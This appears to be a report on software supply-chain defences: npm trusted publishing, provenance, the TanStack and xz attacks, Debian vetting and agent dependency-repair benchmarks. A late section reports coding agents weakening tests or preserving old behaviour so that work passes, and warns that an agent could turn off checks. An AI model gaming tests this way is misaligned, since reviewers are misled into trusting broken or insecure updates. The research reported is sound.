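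TUF can limit the damage from a stolen automatic key to packages whose developers have not yet set up their own keys. A client searches the delegations in order and stops at one that the registry has marked as terminating. If the registry lists Express first, with a terminating delegation to its maintainers, the client will reject malware that a thief signs as Express with the automatic key.

Python's developers have two proposals for using TUF on PyPI that differ in who holds the signing keys. Under PEP 458, accepted in 2020, PyPI signs every release automatically. This protects users from a malicious mirror but not from someone who takes over PyPI's server and steals its online keys. PEP 480 adds keys held by the packages' own developers, which would protect users in the example above. Neither proposal helps a team whose installer doesn't check the TUF metadata, so the team should confirm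 that its installer does before relying on TUF.

Signing releases with a developer's key might not have stopped the axios attackers, because they controlled the lead maintainer's computer and could have used any key he kept there. Requiring a second maintainer's signature would have forced them to deceive two people.

### Trusted publishing and provenance attestations

npm and PyPI have both tackled a more immediate weakness, the long-lived tokens that projects store on their build systems to publish releases. These tokens are what attackers stole in the LiteLLM attack and in the first Shai-Hulud outbreak.

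Trusted publishing replaces long-lived publishing tokens. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes how it works on npm. A maintainer first tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that records where it is running. The workflow sends the token to npm, which checks it and returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

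When a public project publishes this way, npm also attaches a provenance attestation automatically, as GitHub (2025) announced. The attestation is a signed record of which repository, workflow and commit produced the release. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks the workflow's identity token, issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. Nobody has to guard a permanent signing key, but anyone who steals the identity token while the workflow is running can sign as that workflow.

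Trusted publishing lets npm confirm that an upload came from the workflow the maintainer registered. The attestation links the release to its source, and its Sigstore signature lets everyone else confirm that the attestation came from that workflow and that nobody has changed it. None of these shows that the repository is the right one. The creator of a lookalike package can publish it from their own repository with valid provenance, so a useful check has to compare the repository named in the attestation with the one the team expects.

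Teams can't simply refuse every release without an attestation, because that rule would have blocked 83% of PyPI uploads in 2025. Patch Day Alert's *What 14 days of TeamPCP told us about registry defense in 2026* (2026), citing PyPI's own review of 2025, reports that 17% of uploads carried attestations and about 20% came through trusted publishing.

A more practical rule blocks a release that lacks an attestation when the package's previous releases had one. It targets releases like the malicious axios versions, which the attackers published from the command line. It would have helped less with axios's older 0.x line, which the project had never moved to trusted publishing, according to Patch Day Alert.

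### How malicious TanStack releases got valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing anyone's password or npm token. TanStack's Tanner Linsley published an account of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces it.

TanStack had a workflow that measured how a proposed change would affect the size of its packages. It ran automatically on pull requests from strangers and executed the code in them. That morning the attackers opened a pull request titled "WIP: simplify history build". Their code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's workflows share to save time. Two minutes after the workflow saved the cache, the attackers changed the pull request so that it appeared to do nothing, and closed it.

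Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attackers' code ran inside the real release process. The code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. A second merge started the workflow again, and the attackers published another set of releases six minutes after the first.

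Linsley writes that an outside researcher raised the alarm within about 20 minutes. The releases were available for longer than the half hour Dreizler gives, since Linsley was still asking npm to remove them about 70 minutes after the first appeared.

SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, examined why provenance didn't help. Attackers had taken over the process that makes genuine releases, so the attestations were genuine and correctly named the repository, the workflow and the main branch. A check for the expected repository and workflow would have passed.

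Some reports said that the packages met SLSA's Build Level 3, but npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and a signed record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other, so that one build can't poison another's cache and no build can reach the signing secrets. A service that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack. It wouldn't block malicious code that a maintainer had accepted into the source, because it builds whatever the source contains.

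#### Controls that might have stopped the attack

In June, GitHub restricted less trusted workflows from writing to the shared cache. It also changed its standard download step to reject a stranger's code in the riskiest kinds of workflow unless the project explicitly allows it. GitHub doesn't mention TanStack in its account of these changes, but they block the method the attackers used.

Projects can also separate building a release from approving it. Since May, npm has offered staged publishing, in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor, so stolen workflow credentials are not enough to make it public. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished. Staged publishing would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, since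 the maintainers would have seen 84 unplanned releases awaiting approval. But it is optional, and it protects users only if the maintainer checks the release before approving it.

SLSA suggests two further checks. The first is an alert when a workflow publishes a release even though its run failed, which happened both times at TanStack. The alert would have worked there, but Linsley considers it luck that the attackers' code broke the tests. More careful attackers would have left no failed run to notice.

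The second is to have an independent party rebuild the release from the same source on separate machines. The rebuilt package wouldn't contain anything from TanStack's poisoned cache, so comparing the two packages would reveal the added code. This works only when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical file. The rebuild also has to finish before the team installs the release, so the check is more useful for routine updates than for urgent fixes.

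### Other malicious releases with valid provenance

On August 28, attackers published ten malicious versions of openapi-react-query-codegen, a code generator with about 671,000 downloads a month. According to the maintainer's explanation in the fix, quoted in SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the release workflow started whenever a pull request comment contained `npm publish`, no matter who wrote it. The workflow then downloaded the pull request's code and ran it with permission to publish.

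The attackers opened two pull requests and wrote the comment that triggered the publishing workflow. As at TanStack, npm accepted the releases as coming from the project's real workflow. *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (Sharma, 2026) shows their valid provenance. The first public warning came 18 minutes after the first release, and the attackers began publishing a second set less than a minute later. The maintainer later removed the comment trigger and, according to Corgea (2026), revoked the package's trusted publisher setting and its long-lived tokens.

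A program could have detected other oddities without judging the code. The attackers released new versions on four version lines within minutes, including the old 0.5 line, so that projects with caret ranges on any of those lines would accept one. Sharma reports that version 0.5.4 was 136 times the size of 0.5.3. A rule requiring each release to come from a version tag (a label that maintainers attach to a release's source code) would probably have rejected these releases too, because they started from a comment, while the project's normal releases started from a tag.

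Checks on where a release came from can miss an attack if they leave out the branch. On June 1, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026). They didn't touch the protected main branch, but put a fake release workflow on temporary branches. npm accepted the workflow because it checked the file name but not the branch. The attestations correctly recorded the temporary branches, but nobody looked at that field (Proulx, 2026).

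A rule that accepts releases only from the main branch or a version tag would have stopped the Red Hat releases, but not the TanStack releases, because those came from a workflow on the main branch. Checking more of the attestation makes attacks harder, but no field in it records whether the code that ran was the code the maintainers wanted.

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In the attacks above, somebody misused a project's real repository. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a way for attackers to publish another project's package from their own repository.

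npm identified each trusted repository by its name, such as `owner/project`. GitHub also gives every repository and owner a permanent number, which stays the same when they change their names. GitHub included these numbers in the identity token, but npm didn't check them. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository and left the old name in npm's settings, anyone could create a new repository under that name, add a workflow with the right file name, and publish the package.

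Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own and counted more than 1,500 vulnerable npm packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. GitHub already prevents people from reusing the names of some popular repositories, and Bloom says it counted only packages whose old names were available. Zorz reports that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before the fix.

Bloom reported the problem on June 6, and GitHub announced a change on October 2. A newly created trusted publishing setting now expires unless the project uses it successfully within 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Smith (2026), in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*, calls this a small change that closes a gap. The gap may remain for older settings that had already published releases, because GitHub's statement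 to Zorz doesn't make clear whether npm also tied those to a permanent identity. A maintainer who has renamed or moved a repository should therefore check the setting by hand.

A malicious release published this way would also have carried a valid attestation. The repository name in the attestation would match the name in earlier releases, so a program would have to compare the permanent numbers to notice the change.

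Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk, and its figures come from its own customers, so they may not be typical. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages, though that package was only vulnerable to takeover and may have been harmless. At around 350 installations a month, nobody will inspect attestations by hand. If one in 50 raised a false alarm, each developer would face seven false alarms a month.

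### What a program can verify

Automatic checks need a record of what to expect, such as each package's repository, its permanent number, the release workflow and the permitted branches. A team can draw most of this from past releases it trusts. An agent can run the checks, but if it can also edit the record, it can make any release pass. The team therefore needs to decide separately who may change trusted keys and identities.

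The team also has to decide in advance what happens when a check fails. TUF reports the error to the program that requested the update and lets that program decide how to respond. A fixed rule that stops the update is safer than letting a coding agent decide, since the agent could turn off the check just as it could turn off a cooldown. Most false alarms will come from projects that moved to a new repository or changed how they publish, and a person can usually confirm the change from the project's earlier announcements.

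| Question | What a program can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: is this the file that the publisher released? | The file's hash against the lockfile or signed metadata | The release was malicious from the start |
| Freshness: is this the current release? | Version numbers and expiry dates in TUF metadata | The registry doesn't offer TUF, the client has no memory of earlier versions, or a thief with online keys hides a fix until the metadata expire |
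| Origin: which source and workflow produced it? | The attestation against the expected repository, workflow and branch | Attackers run their code inside the real workflow, as at TanStack |
| Change of publisher: did it come the same way as earlier releases? | The publishing account, the repository's permanent number and whether an attestation is missing | A real move causes a false alarm, or attackers control the usual publisher |
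| Intent: is the code meant to do harm? | No signature shows this | A trusted maintainer or a hijacked workflow signs malware |
| Quality: does the release work, and is it secure? | No signature shows this | A genuine release breaks the service or opens a new hole |

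## Vetting by Linux distributions and internal registries

A signature doesn't show whether code is harmful, so somebody has to examine a release or hold it back while others do. Linux distributions have done both for decades. A distribution is a complete operating system that a project such as Debian, Fedora or Ubuntu assembles from thousands of separately written programs. On npm, anyone can install a release moments after its author publishes it. In Debian, a packager, usually a volunteer who didn't write the program, decides whether to take a new release, and the project's rules determine when users get it.

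### One package's route through Debian

Suppose nobody had yet packaged ms, the time converter in the Express example, for Debian. A packager would prepare the source code and sign the upload. According to Debian's *Managing Packages*, the servers accept only uploads signed with the key of a registered developer or maintainer. Debian's developers normally check each other's identity documents before vouching for a key, so a known person is behind each upload.

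A package new to Debian waits for human review in a queue called NEW. A dedicated team has reviewed these packages since the start of 2026. According to Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the team's mandate is to admit packages that are legal to distribute and meet Debian's free-software guidelines and technical policy. The mandate doesn't mention looking for malicious code. *Package Acceptance in Debian* (Tille, 2025) lists manual review of every file and legal uncertainty among the causes of delay.

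The review is usually quick, but its length is hard to predict. Röhling analyzed the team's logs in *Processing times for the NEW queue* (2025) and found a median wait of under 48 hours, though about 2% of packages waited several months or longer. Levsen counted 2,913 packages that had passed in 2025 by mid-November, or roughly ten a day, in *every day, 10 packages make it through NEW* (2025). Two months later, the queue was about 50% longer than at its previous peak, according to a contributor to the mailing-list thread *NEW queue processing causes relaxed treatment of security issues* (2026).

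Later releases of ms skip this review and go straight into unstable, the branch where Debian's developers and some adventurous users try new versions. Before uploading, the packager should test installing, upgrading and removing the package, but Debian's checklist makes comparing it with the previous version optional. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the changed source code packagers read. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article about cooldowns called this "minimal review", which is probably fair for most routine releases.

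Debian's own build machines compile the package, and for Debian's main collection they use only other packages from that collection. A program called britney then checks twice a day whether the release can move from unstable to testing, the branch that will become the next stable version. It applies several conditions:

- The release has spent enough time in unstable. Debian's *Best Packaging Practices* gives the current waits as two, five or ten days for high, medium or low urgency. Most uploads are medium, and passing automated tests can shorten the wait.
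- It has no new release-critical bugs, meaning bugs serious enough to keep a package out of a stable version.
- Everything it depends on is already in testing or can move there at the same time.
- It doesn't break tests that used to pass. Britney looks at the tests of ms itself and of the packages that depend on it, such as debug. Debian's *Solutions to common policy decisions* explains that a new failure either blocks the move or lengthens the wait.
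- Since May 2026, a package new to testing must also be reproducible, and an existing one must not stop being so, according to Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*. In a follow-up message Gevers invited packagers to request exceptions.

These rules have gaps. Britney ignores a failing test that has never passed, and only the waiting period protects users of a package with no tests. The uploader also chooses the urgency, so someone who stole a developer's signing key could pick "high" and wait only two days.

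About every two years Debian freezes testing and releases it as the new stable version, which is what most servers run. After that, changes to stable need approval. The bug has to be important and already fixed in unstable, the fix has to be minimal, and the packager has to send the exact source code changes to the stable release managers.

### Security fixes for old versions

Users of Debian's stable release still need security fixes, but a new version of a program could break their systems. Brockmeier (2025), in *Understanding Debian's security processes*, reports a talk in which the Debian developer Samuel Henrique explained that Debian solves this by backporting fixes. If stable has version 4 of a program and the program's developers fix a hole in version 5, Debian finds the few lines that close the hole and adds them to version 4.

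Debian's rules forbid unrelated changes in a security fix, and the security team verifies each fix before release. A person can read a twenty-line change carefully, but can rarely do the same for a whole new version. Security fixes for stable therefore probably get the most careful human review in Debian, and new versions entering unstable the least. For the same reason, letting a program automatically install security updates for stable is much less risky than letting it install whatever is newest on npm.

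To backport a security fix, maintainers need to know which code changes fix the vulnerability. Freexian (2026), a company that supports old Debian versions, notes that 7zip's developers don't say which of their changes fix CVEs, so backporting is difficult. Some fixes also require too much rewriting to backport. Debian then has to ship a new version or leave the hole open until the next stable release. Debian 13.5, released in May 2026, included a complete new Apache release, according to Help Net Security's *Debian 13.5 point release lands with security fixes, bug patches*.

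Backports also cause false alarms in tools that judge security by version number. If version 5 of a program fixed a hole and Debian backported the fix to version 4, such a tool still reports version 4 as vulnerable. A coding agent could make the same mistake and replace a patched package with an unvetted one from elsewhere. It should look up the package in Debian's security tracker, which lists the fixed version for each branch. The tracker raises false alarms too, and Henrique estimated that roughly 20% of the CVEs reported in Debian's container images concern source code that isn't in the installed program.

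#### How fast the fixes arrive

In 2024 Debian fixed 2,046 CVEs in stable and issued 255 security advisories. Serious fixes go out through a separate security archive as soon as they are ready, but minor ones may wait up to two months for the next scheduled update. These figures don't show the typical delay from disclosure to fix, and a single average would mean little because serious and minor fixes are released on such different schedules.

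Debian's testing branch is the slowest to get security fixes, because most of them go to unstable first and reach testing only after a delay. Debian Wiki's *Debian Testing* advises people who care about security not to prefer it, and suggests that its users take security fixes directly from unstable. So a branch that waits a few days to avoid bad releases can be worse for security than both faster and slower branches if it has no quick way to accept fixes.

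The security workload for Linux distributions is growing. One kernel update for Debian 13 fixed more than 1,300 CVEs, according to Antipov's *1300+ CVE за одно обновление. Linux тонет в находках ИИ* (2026). Ubuntu changed its kernel schedule in September because AI tools were finding so many flaws, Sneddon reported in *Ubuntu speeds up kernel security updates as AI finds more CVEs* (2026). According to OpenNET's *Ubuntu переходит на ускоренный цикл устранения уязвимостей в пакетах с ядром Linux* (2026), a new update cycle starts every week and takes two weeks, one to build the kernel and one to test it. Users can install the kernel after the first week if they accept less testing, and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, promises to publish workarounds within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure.

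Two weeks matches the 14-day deadline that CISA sets for many flaws but is much too long for flaws with a three-day deadline. For those, a team that relies on Ubuntu's kernel would need the workaround or the early version.

Vetted updates can also break things. A message on LWN, a Linux news site, describes a faulty update to a central component of Debian stable. Testers blamed the wrong version, and nobody withdrew the update before the scheduled release.

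### Fedora counts votes

Fedora packagers submit updates to a web service called Bodhi, which places them in a repository named updates-testing. Users who have chosen to test updates install them and vote +1 or −1, usually with a comment. Under Fedora's usual rules, an ordinary update can go to everyone after a week, or sooner if it collects enough positive votes. Updates to packages that a computer needs to start up or install updates must normally wait two weeks or collect more votes. Fedora also runs automated tests on these packages.

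Debian treats five days without a serious bug report as a good sign, though it may only mean that nobody tried the release. A positive vote in Fedora shows that at least one person tried the update. But testers vote on whether the program works, and well-made malware doesn't stop it from working. An attacker with a few accounts could also vote for a malicious update to shorten its wait.

Ubuntu decides which packages enter its development version by running automated tests and checking that the packages still install together. It doesn't use votes or a fixed wait. The Ubuntu Wiki describes the process as derived from Debian's, but without "arbitrary delays" or a check for release-critical bugs.

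### The xz backdoor

Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a compression program, and its library liblzma. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to Lasse Collin, who maintained xz mostly alone. The next year, several accounts with little other history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

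On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published xz 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor in two parts. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files that look like meaningless data to a reader. The script that extracted it and built it into liblzma was only in the tarball, the archive of source code published with each release, so someone who read every change in the repository would not have seen it. The extra file attracted no attention because many projects add generated build scripts to their tarballs.

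The script acted only when someone was building a Debian-style or Fedora-style package for ordinary 64-bit PCs and servers. A developer who compiled xz by hand to test it would probably have got a clean library.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Once loaded into OpenSSH, the backdoor replaced a function that checks cryptographic keys. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

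Debian took version 5.6.0 into unstable on February 26, and it moved to testing on March 5. Fedora included it in Rawhide, its development branch, and in test versions of Fedora 40. The rolling distribution openSUSE Tumbleweed shipped it too. The backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors in programs. Fedora's packager noticed them, and Jia Tan helped to "fix" them. On March 9 Jia Tan published 5.6.1, which hid the problem better. Jia Tan and another account later asked Ubuntu and Debian to adopt it.

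Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring database performance on a machine running Debian unstable and noticed that failed SSH logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. Logging in also took about half a second longer than before. He traced the delay to liblzma and remembered odd Valgrind errors from a few weeks earlier. He told Debian on March 28 and published his findings the next day. Debian returned to the older code, and Henrique says the fix reached testing in about 24 hours.

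The xz backdoor never reached a stable version of Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, so nearly all production servers were unaffected. Distributions deserve some credit because they gave the new release to people who had chosen development versions, and one of those people found the backdoor before it went any further. If xz had been an npm dependency with a caret range, production servers could have installed the compromised release on the first day.

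Without Freund's curiosity, though, the backdoor might well have shipped in Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, both due in late April. The packagers had missed it, the tests had passed, and Debian's waiting period for packages entering its testing branch had ended more than three weeks before the discovery. The distributions' own change to OpenSSH had also given the attacker a way in.

Debian's new reproducibility rule wouldn't have helped, because rebuilding from the same tarball produces the same backdoored library. Comparing the tarball with the repository would have revealed the extra script. A program can do this, though it would also flag many harmless generated files.

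### The OpenSSL flaw that Debian added

People who vet software can also introduce security flaws. Debian's packager for OpenSSL, a library that generates encryption keys, did this in 2006 while trying to get rid of Valgrind warnings about uninitialized memory. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing two lines of code, one of which fed random data into the key generator, and an OpenSSL developer replied in favor.

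Without that line, almost the only thing that varied from one key to the next was the program's process ID, which had at most 32,768 possible values. An attacker could generate every possible SSH key of a given type and size in advance and try them all. The flawed package entered Debian's unstable distribution in September 2006 and the stable release in April 2007, and Ubuntu inherited it. The Debian developer Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Debian announced it in May 2008, some 20 months after the upload. Installing the fix didn't repair existing weak keys, so administrators had to find and replace them.

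People who got OpenSSL directly from its developers were safe. The weak keys worked normally, so ordinary tests could not detect the flaw. A test that generated 100,000 keys and looked for duplicates would have found it, but nobody had thought to write one. A coding agent told to clear a list of warnings could easily make the same change.

### Which check stops which problem

Identity checks, review, tests and waiting each stop different problems. The table applies Debian's checks to both of these cases and to the hijacked axios release of March 2026, as if axios had reached users only through Debian.

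| Check | Hijacked axios release | xz backdoor | OpenSSL flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified uploader | A stolen npm password isn't enough; a Debian packager has to upload the release | No help, since honest packagers uploaded it | Showed who made the change, but didn't prevent it |
| Human review | The new dependency, plain-crypto-js, would need its own review | Missed the script in the tarball | An OpenSSL developer supported the change |
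| Automated checks | Would block it while plain-crypto-js was missing from Debian | Passed, apart from Valgrind errors that the attacker explained away | Passed |
| Waiting | Two days would be plenty, since npm removed it in three hours | Five days was too short; the wait for a stable version was long enough | Seven months before the stable release was too short |

Several of Debian's safeguards would probably each have stopped the axios attack, even if no one had recognized the malware. The strongest is that a package can depend only on other packages in Debian, so an attacker can't bring in a new dependency with a patch release. Having an identified person upload each package helps against stolen registry accounts, but not against a malicious author whom the packager trusts.

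All this takes a lot of volunteer work, and it covers only a small part of what developers use. Debian 13 has about 70,000 packages of all kinds, while npm alone has millions. Each Debian branch normally has only one version of a package, but the Express example needs two versions of the statuses package. A team can get its operating system, web server and encryption library from a distribution, but it will usually need a language registry for the rest.

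### Upload queues for npm and PyPI

Paterson wants language registries to adopt upload queues in place of cooldowns, and he cites Debian as a successful example. As Brockmeier describes the proposal, scanners and volunteers could examine a release while the registry held it back, and the registry would notify all the project's maintainers that it was coming. A maintainer whose account had been stolen would have days to object, and stolen accounts would be less valuable to attackers.

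An upload queue protects people who have never heard of cooldowns, and each registry would have to build it only once. Paterson complains that cooldowns need separate work in every package manager and every project. One of Brockmeier's readers points out that the two are otherwise much alike, since a queue is effectively a default cooldown that the registry's server enforces.

Urgent fixes are the main difficulty, because they would need a way to skip the queue. If authors could mark their own releases as urgent, an attacker with a stolen password could do it too. If registry staff had to approve each request, the registry would need a lot of people. Even if authors requested urgent treatment for only 1% of PyPI's roughly 1,650 daily packages, staff would have to judge 16 or 17 a day within hours, which is more than Debian's reviewers pass through NEW.

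Brockmeier's readers also pointed out that many packages have a single maintainer, who may be away for the weekend and miss the notification. An author who adds a feature to one library to use it in another would have to wait for each release in turn. One reader suggested giving a held release to anyone who requests that exact version. This would help the author, but a coding agent that looks up the newest version and writes its number into the manifest would inadvertently bypass the hold.

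As of April 2026, PyPI had not announced plans for a queue. npm's staged publishing ends as soon as a maintainer approves the release, so outsiders get no fixed period to review it.

### Company registries

A company can run an internal registry, a server that keeps copies of outside packages, and make its developers, build servers and agents install from there. It can do this without waiting for npm or PyPI to change. The server that Jurković described admits every release once it is a week old. A stricter server admits only packages, or exact versions, that somebody has approved.

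An internal registry can apply a waiting period even to tools such as Go and Maven that have none of their own. It also records downloads, so when a release is reported as hijacked, the company can look up which machines fetched it. Each approval applies to the whole company, so most packages that agents install will need no new decision because the company already uses them.

The staff time needed for vetting depends mainly on how much code people read. The figures for the software company in the *One Detector Fits All* study imply about 12 new releases a day. Reviewing each for an hour would take around 4,500 hours a year, or two and a half full-time jobs, and an hour isn't long enough to find something like the xz backdoor. If people reviewed only the releases a scanner flagged, the false alarms would take about 450 hours a year. Most companies would do better to admit routine releases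 after automatic checks and a waiting period, and save their reviewers for new packages and alerts.

Companies can also share the work of vetting packages. Brockmeier's readers mention cargo vet, a Rust tool that records which package versions somebody has audited and lets one organization accept another's audits. Somebody still has to do the audits, and how well the tool protects its users depends on their quality.

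An approved list can increase the risk of patching late if nobody maintains it. A version with no known vulnerabilities in January may have a published one by June, and the internal registry will keep serving it. Somebody has to withdraw such versions and be able to approve a fix within hours, including on weekends. If approval takes two weeks, developers will look for ways around it, such as copying outside code into their own project, where update bots and scanners may not recognize it.

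Setup mistakes can also undo the protection. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that he could run his own code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft, by publishing packages on public registries under the names of the companies' private packages. He gave some of them very high version numbers, and installation tools that checked both public and internal registries chose his because the version was higher. Companies can prevent this by making the internal registry the only source that installation tools can reach, and by configuring it never to fetch packages with private names from outside.

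## Testing an update, releasing it in stages and undoing it

An internal registry can keep out unapproved packages, but an approved release from honest maintainers can still break the service. A team can find some faults by running its tests before merging the update, and others by installing it on a few machines before the rest.

### How often "compatible" releases break programs

Under semantic versioning, only a major release should break the programs that use a package. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023) checked this on npm by running the installation and test scripts of 3,230 releases of 384 packages and tracing each error to its cause. About 12% of the packages and 14% of the releases broke because of a non-major dependency update. Most packages have several dependencies, so the chance that any single update breaks something is much lower.

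*Breaking Bad?* (2021) compared types of release among Java libraries on Maven Central. The odds that an upgrade broke a program were 0.64 times as high for a minor release as for a major one, and 0.40 times as high for a patch. So if major releases broke 10% of the programs that used them, minor releases would break 6.6%, patches 4.3%, and initial development releases (those numbered below 1.0) about 14.5%. A rule that approves patches automatically should therefore be stricter about a change from 0.4.1 to 0.4.2 than about one from 4.4.1 to 4.4.2.

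Maintainers also break other programs by accident. *Putting the Semantics into Semantic Versioning* (2020) describes minor releases that did this, followed by further minor releases that reversed the change. Developers tend to save major version numbers for large, planned breaks. The version number therefore reflects what the maintainer intended, and users can't rely on it to detect mistakes.

### How much the tests cover

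Most teams that merge updates automatically rely on their own tests to catch these mistakes. In *Can we trust tests to automate dependency updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2022) listed every call from 521 well-tested Java projects into their dependencies and recorded which of those calls the projects' tests made. On average, the tests covered 58% of calls to direct dependencies and 21% of calls to transitive ones.

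A test can call a function without checking its result. In 262 of the projects, the researchers planted small faults in dependency functions that the tests called, for example by replacing a "greater than" with a "not equal". Across more than 1.1 million such artificial updates, the tests detected 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. Multiplying these detection rates by coverage suggests the tests would catch only about 27% of small faults in direct dependencies and 7% in transitive ones.

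That estimate is rough because it multiplies averages from two different sets of projects. Real faulty releases often fail more obviously than a program with one changed operator, so tests probably catch more of them. But these projects were chosen for their good testing, and tests in an ordinary project may catch fewer.

Hejderup and Gousios also built Uppdatera, a tool that lists the functions that changed between two versions of a dependency and works out which of them the project can reach, without running the program. It found 74% of the planted faults in direct dependencies and 64% in transitive ones. In 22 real Dependabot updates, it identified three harmful changes that the tests had missed and three dependencies that the project no longer used. However, it raises more false alarms than tests do, because a changed function may still behave the same way.

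The two methods work well together. If the tool finds a changed function that no test reaches, a developer or an agent can write a test for it. They should run the new test on the old version first, so that it captures how the service behaved before the update.

Extensive checks can still miss a fault. Spotify runs nearly 3,000 production services and merges most of its large-scale automated changes without human approval once they pass safety checks. Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that in 2026 an automated dependency upgrade passed those checks, then failed in production and affected users.

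### How well agents repair broken updates

Most updates need no repair. Fan, Yin and Chen (2026), in *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?*, searched for troublesome dependency pull requests using words such as "fix" and "rollback". Only 72 of the 497 they labeled (14.5%) had needed substantial changes, and the share among all updates is probably lower.

Predicting which updates will need repair is hard. Fan and colleagues trained a simple program on pull request titles and a few labels, such as whether a bot had opened the request. The 20% of requests it ranked riskiest included 37 of the 72 repairs. A team that used agents only on those requests would save a lot of money but miss nearly half of the repairs. A language model given 60 of the requests without the project's code identified only 5 of the 12 that had needed repair. Neither method is accurate enough to replace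 running the tests.

Two groups have measured how well agents make the repairs, with very different results. (Confusingly, both named their benchmark DepBench.)

*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades that had required people to change their project's code. The agents had an hour for each upgrade and could run the project's existing tests, but couldn't see the developers' repair or the final tests used for grading. The best combination of tool and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 100 of the 203 (49.3%). The same model solved only 70 in Claude Code, so the tool a model runs in can make a large difference. All ten combinations failed on 65 of the upgrades.

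*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 82% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 90% with GPT-5.5 on 95 tasks. The tasks were major upgrades of ten popular, well-documented libraries, such as the move from version 4 to 5 of JUnit, a Java testing tool. Models have probably seen many examples of these upgrades in training. Every method in the detailed comparison solved all 23 tasks that mainly required new import paths, but the best solved 65% to 70% of those that required restructuring the code.

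Luo's result is a better guide for unfamiliar upgrades, and Yang's is better for well-known ones. Both figures are probably too low for the best agents of late 2026. Luo and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to help classify the agents' failures, but didn't test it on the upgrades.

In Yang's tests, giving agents a library's raw changelog or migration guide lowered their success rates by 7 to 23 percentage points. The agents often wrongly concluded that the project needed no changes. Success rates rose when a first step reduced the documentation to short rules, such as which new function replaces an old one, and a second step found where each rule applied.

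Luo and colleagues found something similar when they gave agents written instructions to extract such rules, search the whole project for affected code and test again after the last edit. Copilot CLI then solved 115 upgrades instead of 100, and Codex 105 instead of 99, although some of the gain may be luck. At J.P. Morgan, Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues had already combined a summary agent with a coding agent in *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (2025), but they tested the system on only three synthetic projects.

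#### Repairs that pass the tests and remove the protection

An agent whose goal is to pass the test suite can do so without making a correct repair, most crudely by weakening the tests. Luo and colleagues found clear cases of weakened tests in 71 of the 1,262 failed attempts (5.6%). The benchmark's hidden tests exposed the failures, but a normal project has no hidden tests, and the reviewer sees only that all the tests passed.

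A subtler way is to preserve the old behavior that the update was supposed to change. One task upgraded the query engine in ArcadeDB, a database. The new engine reports an error when a sum is too large for a "long" integer. Two agents wrote their own replacement for part of the engine to keep the sum working as before, so the project still behaved like the old version even though its manifest listed the new one.

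This could be dangerous in a security update. Suppose a fixed release of ms refuses the very long text that could freeze the service, but one of the service's old tests uses a long text. An agent could make the test pass by copying the old conversion function into the project. Dependabot would close its alert because the lockfile lists the fixed version, but attackers could still freeze the service.

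Correct repairs often require changes to tests, so forbidding agents to edit them isn't a full solution. In 142 of Luo's 203 upgrades (70%), the developers themselves changed existing expectations or test data to match the new version. A better approach is to also run the original tests from a copy the agent can't edit, and have a person review each test the agent changed. The reviewer should check whether the library's documentation specifies the new result, and whether the agent added code that bypasses the new version.

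### Releasing to a few machines first

Some faults appear only with real users, data or hardware. In a staged release, a team installs the update on a small group of machines, monitors them, and expands to larger groups if they keep working properly. The team decides beforehand what to measure, such as crashes, failed requests or completed purchases, and how bad a measure may get before the expansion stops.

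Spotify releases its app to employees first, then to alpha testers, beta testers, 1% of users and finally everyone, according to daily.dev's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*. A program carries out the predictable steps, and human release managers decide the unclear cases.

#### The chance of seeing a fault

Suppose a team has 10,000 machines and updates 1% of them first. The update has a fault that shows on one machine in 50. Each updated machine has a 98% chance of looking fine, so the chance that all 100 do is

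0.98^100 ≈ 13%

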